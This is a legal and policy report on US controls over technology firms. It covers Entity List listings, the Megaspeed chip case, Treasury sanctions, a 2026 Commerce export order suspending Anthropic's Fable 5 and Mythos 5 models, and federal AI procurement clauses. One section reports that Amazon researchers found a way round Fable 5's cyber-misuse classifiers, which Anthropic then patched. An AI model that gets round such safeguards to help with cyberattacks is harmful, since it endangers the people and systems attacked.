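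Some entries carry a footnote that extends the ban to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Kharon noted that in September 2025 the bureau applied the footnote to the chip designer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and a subsidiary, citing their production of advanced chips. Without the footnote, a foreign factory that uses American equipment is often still allowed to supply a listed company.

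A listing does not freeze the company's money or forbid Americans to buy from it.

### Asking to be removed

To ask for removal, a listed company writes to the committee's chair with its reasons and any supporting information. The bureau may remove a company that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. The regulation's wording is "may", so a company that meets the test still has no right to removal.

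This wording fits a company that has changed its conduct better than one that never did what officials suspected. The second company has nothing to stop, so it has to show that it is not a risk, perhaps without knowing which facts persuaded the committee. Zhipu, for example, would have to guess which of its research projects or customers had worried officials and account for all the likely ones. A sensible petition therefore covers who owns the company, who its customers are, where past shipments ended up and what the company now does to prevent diversion.

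The committee must vote on a petition within 30 days after the chair circulates it to the other agencies, the same limit as for a proposal to list a company. The rules set no deadline for circulating the petition, and the members can postpone the vote by unanimous agreement. The reply must state the decision and say that it is final, but it need not give reasons. The bureau's ordinary appeals procedure does not apply.

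Commerce listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 for supplying Egypt with technology used in censorship and surveillance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Entity List export restrictions modified* records entries for the company in six countries. Sandvine agreed to leave dozens of undemocratic markets, and Commerce removed it that October. Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in Xinjiang, petitioned for removal but was still on the list two years after its listing, when the D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it.

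An organization can be removed from the list for reasons other than its conduct. The notice that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear and rare-earth bodies. The stated reasons were energy cooperation, supply chains for critical minerals and a commitment between the two countries' leaders, and the notice contained no finding that the three had changed their conduct. Sandvine changed its business and India had a valuable relationship with Washington, but a company that can argue only that officials got the facts wrong has neither to offer.

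The Federal Register prints every removal, but there seems to be no official running total. In February 2024 Commerce added two companies and removed one. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added 26 entries and removed two companies, one of them Sandvine. On the day it listed Zhipu, Commerce added 27 companies in two rules (the second is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List*, 2025) and removed the three Indian bodies. Together, these batches had about nine additions for each removal. The true ratio is probably higher, because these batches are unusual in including any removals. Commerce added 82 more parties in March 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports restricted to 82 more entities*, and another 32 that September.

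The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The review should catch companies that no longer belong on the list. But most entries probably get much less than half an hour, because spending that long on each of 3,400 entries would take one official in each participating agency 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

### What a court can still hear

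Export decisions are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, but federal law makes an exception for fines. A company that Commerce wants to fine for breaking the export rules can demand a hearing on the record before an administrative law judge. Commerce can cut the same company off from American technology without offering a hearing at all, although this may cost the company far more than a fine. The difference makes some sense, since a fine punishes a past act that someone has to prove, while a listing is meant to prevent a future one. That reasoning is less convincing when Commerce accuses the company of past acts in the listing notice, as it does in many cases.

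Companies can still bring three kinds of claim, one of which is that the government acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. An American company on the list would probably have a good case, because the general listing rule does not cover US persons. A company that the committee had listed without a majority might also have one.

A listed company can also sue for records. The exemption doesn't cover section 552 of the procedure statute, the Freedom of Information Act, so the courts could hear the recent dispute over the committee's documents. Officials can still withhold classified files and much of what they hold on licences. The remaining claims are constitutional, chiefly that the government gave the company no notice or chance to reply. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. et al v. Raimondo et al* (2021), the mill's owner brought both *ultra vires* and constitutional claims in the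 U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. It relied on the *ultra vires* claims when it asked for an early order, which the court denied.

### Megaspeed, from first suspicion to listing

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's AI chips. The Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the case in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November 2026:

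- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- **After the inspection:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

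Commerce paused its own inquiry into Megaspeed at the Justice Department's request, and no charges had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell criticised Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company. On 23 November, six days after the joint statement, Commerce filed a rule listing Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The restrictions took effect that day, IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) reports. News of the listing broke on 24 November, and the Federal Register published the rule the next day.

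Megaspeed was listed about seventeen months after the inspection, although the committee needs only a majority vote and 30 days to act. Megaspeed already knew it was under investigation, since agents had visited its site and questioned its chief executive, so the usual concern about alerting a suspect doesn't seem to explain the delay. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to ask Commerce to wait. The joint statement cites no new evidence from that period, but it does cite the "significant public attention" of the preceding week, so publicity probably influenced the timing.

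The rule bases the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, and does not find that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. It also does not specify which chips went where. Prosecutors would have to prove such details beyond reasonable doubt, and they have been willing to try in similar cases. According to the joint statement, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged seventeen defendants with smuggling chips, in six investigations.

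Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore's authorities had looked into Alice Huang earlier and found no basis to prosecute because the chips had only passed through the country, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A new inquiry into Megaspeed continues. Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so it could clear Megaspeed of breaking Singaporean law without contradicting the American listing.

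One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, though the rule does not identify it as one. Apex is registered in a Singapore building that Alibaba leases with its shopping business Lazada (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues.

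Alibaba's denial may not help Apex much even if it is true, because the rule covers the risk of diversion, and a company can pose that risk without ever having diverted a chip. Apex can petition the committee, where it would need every agency's vote, or bring one of the narrow claims that courts still allow. Alibaba has broader grounds to challenge the Pentagon, which it sued in June over its place on the Chinese military companies list, according to the Associated Press' *Alibaba sues the U.S. for 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). The judge in that case can consider whether the Pentagon's evidence supports its conclusion.

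### How the Treasury's sanctions differ

Staff at the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control write a memorandum setting out the evidence against a company, which may be classified. They normally consult the State and Justice departments, but there is no interagency vote. The office then publishes the company's name without warning.

The resulting asset freeze also covers companies that are not on any list. Under the office's 50 per cent rule, it applies to any company in which sanctioned parties together own at least half, directly or indirectly. If one sanctioned person owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, the company's assets are frozen. Banks therefore have to check who owns a company as well as whether it is listed.

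Commerce's list has traditionally covered only the companies it names, so Zhipu needed ten entries. Commerce listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but did not list Inspur's foreign subsidiaries until March 2025, a gap that Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* called a critical loophole. In September 2025 Commerce adopted its own half-ownership rule, described in Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), and in November suspended it for a year.

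The Treasury's delisting rule (31 C.F.R. § 501.807) is better suited to correcting mistakes than Commerce's, because it expressly lets a target argue that there was never a sufficient basis for the sanctions. A target can also argue that circumstances have changed, or propose a remedy such as a reorganisation or the resignation of a particular director. The aluminium producer Rusal got off the list by proposing a remedy in this way. It was delisted in January 2019, nine months after the Treasury had sanctioned it along with its main owner, the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. Deripaska cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70% to under 45%, below the 50% threshold.

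The office says it removes hundreds of names each year, including those of people who have died and those listed under programmes that have ended. It sets no deadline for deciding a petition, and many petitioners wait for years. A target whose petition is denied, or who tires of waiting, can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge will review the Treasury's file, though with deference. If the Treasury had frozen Apex's assets, the company would have a stronger legal position but would be in much worse trouble while it waited for a ruling.

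## An export-control order against a single AI model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against a seller rather than a buyer when it ordered Anthropic not to let any foreigner use its two newest AI models without a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US export control on a specific frontier model, one of the most capable available. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it.

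### From launch to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack, through Project Glasswing. It sold Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because Fable 5 has the same underlying model, the safety of selling it to the public depended on its safeguards.

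Researchers at Amazon then reported a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, the law firm HSF Kramer reports. That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company announced it was switching off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

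Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

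Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order, lists three commitments recorded in the withdrawal letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the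 controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

### How a rule about foreigners switched off the models for everyone

Commerce normally changes its export rules by publishing them in the Federal Register. An "is informed" letter is faster and can stay secret, even from the recipient's competitors. The export regulations already require a licence under general conditions, for instance when a shipment might end up with a hostile army. In the letter, officials tell one company that a particular kind of transaction meets such a condition. The licence requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. Commerce has used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China.

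Lutnick cited two sources of authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 export control act, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One example it gives of such a control is informing a person that a licence is required, which helps the government. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

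The worldwide shutdown came from the deemed-export rule. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads controlled design documents in a California office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. An employer can comply with such a rule because it knows who its engineers are and can restrict access to the documents. Lutnick applied the rule to a product with hundreds of millions of potential users. A French student in Boston could not lawfully use Fable 5, while an American roommate on the same internet connection could.

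Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from Americans. A customer opens an account with an email address and a registration form that doesn't ask for nationality, and anyone can disguise their location with a commercial VPN, as the R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have left foreigners inside the United States with access, and giving any of them access could have been a violation. R Street also noted that an American could still lawfully query the model and pass the answers on. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship, which would make a more selective shutdown possible in future.

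The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. It also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Whether Commerce had the power

The main legal objection, set out in the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that using a model over the internet is not an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form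 of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it towards the source code.

The bureau's earlier advice supports the same conclusion. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as no export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the order came, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of remote use. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power, though courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law.

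The order's reach is a separate problem, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries and the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Four House members, two from each party, also asked Lutnick in a letter whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process required by section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

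Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review. He said it did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony explains why the State, Defense and Energy departments did not sign off on the letter, but not how the models came to count as an emerging technology.

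Outside lawyers have offered the government better arguments on access. One is that if a rival can rebuild much of a model's ability from its answers, a process called distillation, then access may amount to a release of the technology. Another, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. The user undoubtedly receives the answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein judged the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it far from clear that remote use counts as an export.

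Rozenshtein's theory fits the government's worry about cyberattacks much better than it fits the order, which covered requests for recipes as well as attack code. To justify the whole ban, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest, a factual question on which the two sides disagreed.

The objectors seem to have the better reading of the regulations, but they might still have lost in court. Under the narrow *ultra vires* review that applies to export controls, the government's strained reading of the word "release" may not be enough to defeat the order. The missing public-notice process looks like a stronger ground for a challenge because Congress specifically required that step.

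### The Legion lawsuit

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, which it had built on Fable 5, and its developers include Canadians who work in Canada. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the export control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has excluded from the President's emergency economic powers. Lutnick's letter was based on export law, so this second argument would have mattered most if the government had turned to those emergency powers.

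Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the order was lifted a week after Legion sued and that Legion then dropped the case. A judge cannot cancel an order that no longer exists, and sovereign immunity would probably have prevented Legion from recovering its losses. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if the same party is likely to face it again and it always ends too soon for a ruling. Legion could have argued for this exception because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay for that argument.

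### Emergency measure or political pressure

One argument for treating the matter as an emergency is that anyone who removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, so a credible report of a bypass called for a quick response. The report was credible because it came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official also told Axios the administration had tried to get the release paused. Gizmodo noted that officials had reportedly worried earlier that entities connected to China had obtained access to Mythos.

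Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the argument an export lawyer would make for the order, that the government should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Judges reason similarly when they grant a temporary restraining order. But a federal restraining order issued without notice normally expires after 14 days and leads to a hearing, while Lutnick's order applied "until further notice".

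The evidence on how serious the bypass was mostly favours Anthropic. The company found that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstrated attack, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. If so, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still get the same result from other models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

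Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake. A narrow bypass can also be an early sign of a wider one, which testing only the narrow one would miss. But the government offered little in reply. Anthropic received only verbal evidence at first. Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers pressed him, he referred them to the centre that, according to Anthropic, had viewed the safeguards favourably.

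There are also reasons to suspect a grudge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in their dispute over military use of its models. A California judge called that designation unlawful retaliation in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, however, a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). When the export order arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude Anthropic. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models.

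However, Hegseth's pleasure is weak evidence of Lutnick's motives, and within two weeks the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which is hard to explain as hostility to Anthropic. Officials were probably worried about cyber capabilities in general and had no settled way of dealing with them. Even if the order was sincere, it may have been disproportionate, and its choice of whom to bar is the hardest part to defend. If the bypass was dangerous, it was dangerous in American hands too, yet the order left Americans legally free to use Fable 5 and shut out British government testers.

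Much depends on what officials asked Anthropic to do before 12 June and what evidence they showed it. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix a grave flaw, while Anthropic described a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The four House members asked for this history. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued that even a sound technical case needed a standard process for testing the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy.

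### Voluntary review and the release of GPT-5.6

The administration had already chosen a gentler, voluntary approach. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers stay out. Agencies had until 1 August to build the system, and it did not yet exist when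 Fable 5 was released.

The executive order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Lutnick's letter probably doesn't contradict this in law, though it appears to, because the clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. Commerce could therefore keep the review voluntary and still require a licence under export law. Kessler linked the review to export controls when a congressman asked how the government could get the next lab to cooperate. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

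In late June, the government turned to OpenAI next. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its participation as voluntary but did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default". CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

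Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials involved and called the process a "collaborative back and forth". A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

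The official was formally correct, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But the White House made its request while Fable 5 was still offline, and OpenAI could see the consequences of an order. In both cases, officials chose who could use the new model while the same centre tested it. OpenAI had an easier time because it kept control of its launch and did not have to take a product away from paying customers. A lab comparing the two cases would have good reason to accept the next request.

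The voluntary system remains hard to examine. The White House announced on 3 August that its testing framework was final but did not disclose the document, the tests or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitments are "morally binding", a phrase quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which leaves export law as the part of the system with legal penalties.

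### Why Anthropic negotiated

Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's designation, but the export order was a worse case to bring. Courts would have reviewed it much more narrowly, and a preliminary ruling might have taken weeks while the company's best models stayed offline. Officials could restore access with one letter, and engineers could address the complaint about the safeguards.

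Anthropic also had a stock-market listing to protect. It had confidentially filed for one shortly before the order, after a funding round in May that valued it at $965 billion. Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off its models again, could have stood in the way of the listing. A lawsuit would have prolonged the hostility without quickly removing the risk of another shutdown.

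Anthropic's own policy position also made a legal challenge awkward. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if third-party assessment shows unacceptable risks. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that it supported such a power, provided it came from a transparent and fair statutory process. The company could have sued only over the lack of such a process, but a win might have left the government with no quick way to stop a release that really was dangerous.

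Under the settlement, Anthropic got its customers back and made commitments to the government that no statute requires. The legal questions remain where they were on 12 June. No judge has decided whether a chatbot's answer to a foreigner is an export, or whether a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence can support a ban on all foreigners. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

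The Japanese lab Sakana AI advertised a new model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls, and Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use models whose weights they can hold themselves, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. A customer who holds the weights can keep running a model after an order like Lutnick's, whether or not the order is lawful.

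## Government purchasing rules as AI policy

Lutnick needed a suitable export statute to control who could use Fable 5. An agency can set the terms on which it buys AI much more easily, by writing them into its contracts. US officials have used contracts to stop suppliers from limiting how the government uses their models, to influence how models answer on contested subjects, and to keep Chinese models off government systems.

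### From one contract to the whole market

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the federal government's central purchasing agency. It runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, so a clause added there reaches many agencies at once. In March 2026, GSA proposed a clause for AI. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would override any conflicting commercial terms and make the contractor responsible for its AI provider, even though the provider had not signed the contract.

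Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its AI model from a provider whose click-through terms it cannot negotiate, yet it would have had to certify that the provider complied with every part of the clause. Lawyers call passing on duties in this way "flow-down". The company can ask the provider to accept the government's terms, find another provider or stop selling to the government. If enough contractors ask, the provider may find it cheapest to accept the terms for all its customers.

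Whether a purchasing rule changes the public version of a chatbot depends on what it costs to keep a separate government version. Anthropic and OpenAI already offer government versions, so they can accept different terms of use for officials without changing the public version. Keeping two versions costs more when a rule concerns how a developer trains the model. Some contractors will also go further than a rule requires. After an appeals court backed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

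GSA's June draft would have required contractors to pass duties down the whole supply chain, even to developers and operators that had not signed the main contract (Holland & Knight, 2026). PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so a developer may never learn that a contractor is using its model. In the final version, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the clause excludes AI that contractors use internally, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

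### "Any lawful use"

AI companies publish usage policies that forbid some uses the law allows. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to remove those limits in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted new models in service within 30 days of public release, and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

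When a contract allows any lawful use, the law is the only limit on use, and the protection it gives varies by subject. No US statute bans autonomous weapons outright, and the main rules on them are in a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite, so the Pentagon largely decides which uses of these weapons are lawful.

The 180 days ran out on 8 July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the standard clause, but it has made individual deals on similar terms. In May, the South China Morning Post reported, it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". That phrase alone does not show whether any company kept its own limits. Anthropic was not included because of its dispute with the Pentagon over safety restrictions, according to the German broadcaster DW.

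GSA's March draft would have taken the same approach across the civilian government. It gave agencies an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A lab would therefore probably have had to switch off a separate filter enforcing its policy, but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training. Yet the draft also required vendors to report, within seven days, changes that weakened certain safety guardrails.

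By June, the General Services Administration (GSA) had dropped the broad licence from its draft AI contract clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft limited agencies to the purposes and scope of each contract and to the model's commercially available features. The final clause took effect on 19 October. It still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but neither Wiley nor Will reports that the broad licence returned.

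### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which covers large language models that federal agencies buy. The order, as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

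That exception lets a developer comply by disclosure. A company that instructs its model to treat a contested question in a particular way, and shows officials the instruction, has a good argument that it meets the order. In the order's opening section, Trump also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, and presented the rule as one about the government's own purchases.

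The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance required vendors to supply documents showing compliance. GSA's March draft went further. It let agencies test models against their own benchmarks without disclosing the tests, and it required a vendor that lost its contract for breaking the principles to pay for removing its system. The June draft gave vendors written notice, information about the government's reasons and a chance to fix the problem before termination.

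The final clause drops most of the "unbiased AI principles". A contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and its liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. But agencies may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". The June draft allowed them to suspend a model only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. The final clause allows suspension "at any time", so an official who dislikes a model's answers may have little need to prove a breach.

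Commentators were mostly relieved. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though with less room than before.

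The order remains in force, and the Pentagon is carrying it out separately. On 20 October, a day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for requesting documents from bidders and writing the principles into contracts. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a purchase. A company that sells the same model to civilian agencies and the military may therefore face two versions of the rule.

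### Bans on Chinese models

Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, New York and Virginia followed within two weeks, and other states have since done the same. In its defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Civilian agencies had no common rule on DeepSeek until the Homeland Security secretary's order of 24 July 2026, which did not cover models from other Chinese developers. A broader bill introduced in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have a federal council list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that agencies could not normally buy or use. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

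GSA's March draft required "only American AI Systems" and prohibited components made or controlled by non-US entities. This would have excluded French and Canadian models as well as Chinese ones, and perhaps a great deal of shared open-source code. Under the June draft, contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of models from US-incorporated companies free of foreign control.

Under the final clause, a contractor need not pass the foreign-control requirements down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Models with only their weights published are not exempt. These include the best-known Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, but also most American open-weight models, whose developers must rely on being American to meet the requirements. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies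 that objected to the June draft, and the objections included its possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

### What an unwilling supplier can do

A company that objects to a term in a planned contract can file a bid protest, a complaint about how an agency is buying. It can file with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress, or with the Court of Federal Claims. It must normally file before bids are due, because both treat a bidder who loses without having objected as having accepted the terms. An agency generally cannot award the contract while a GAO protest is pending. GAO usually decides within 100 days, and agencies nearly always follow its recommendations. The court can issue an injunction, but it can award money only for the cost of preparing the bid, not for lost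 profit.

Bid protests work better against mistakes in choosing a winner than against the government's requirements. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports that one company sued in 2026 over a $450 million Army award, alleging that officials had used AI inappropriately to make the decision. A court can check that kind of allegation against the Army's own rules. A bidder that objects to the "any lawful use" term has to show that it restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify, and reviewers give agencies extra latitude on national defence.

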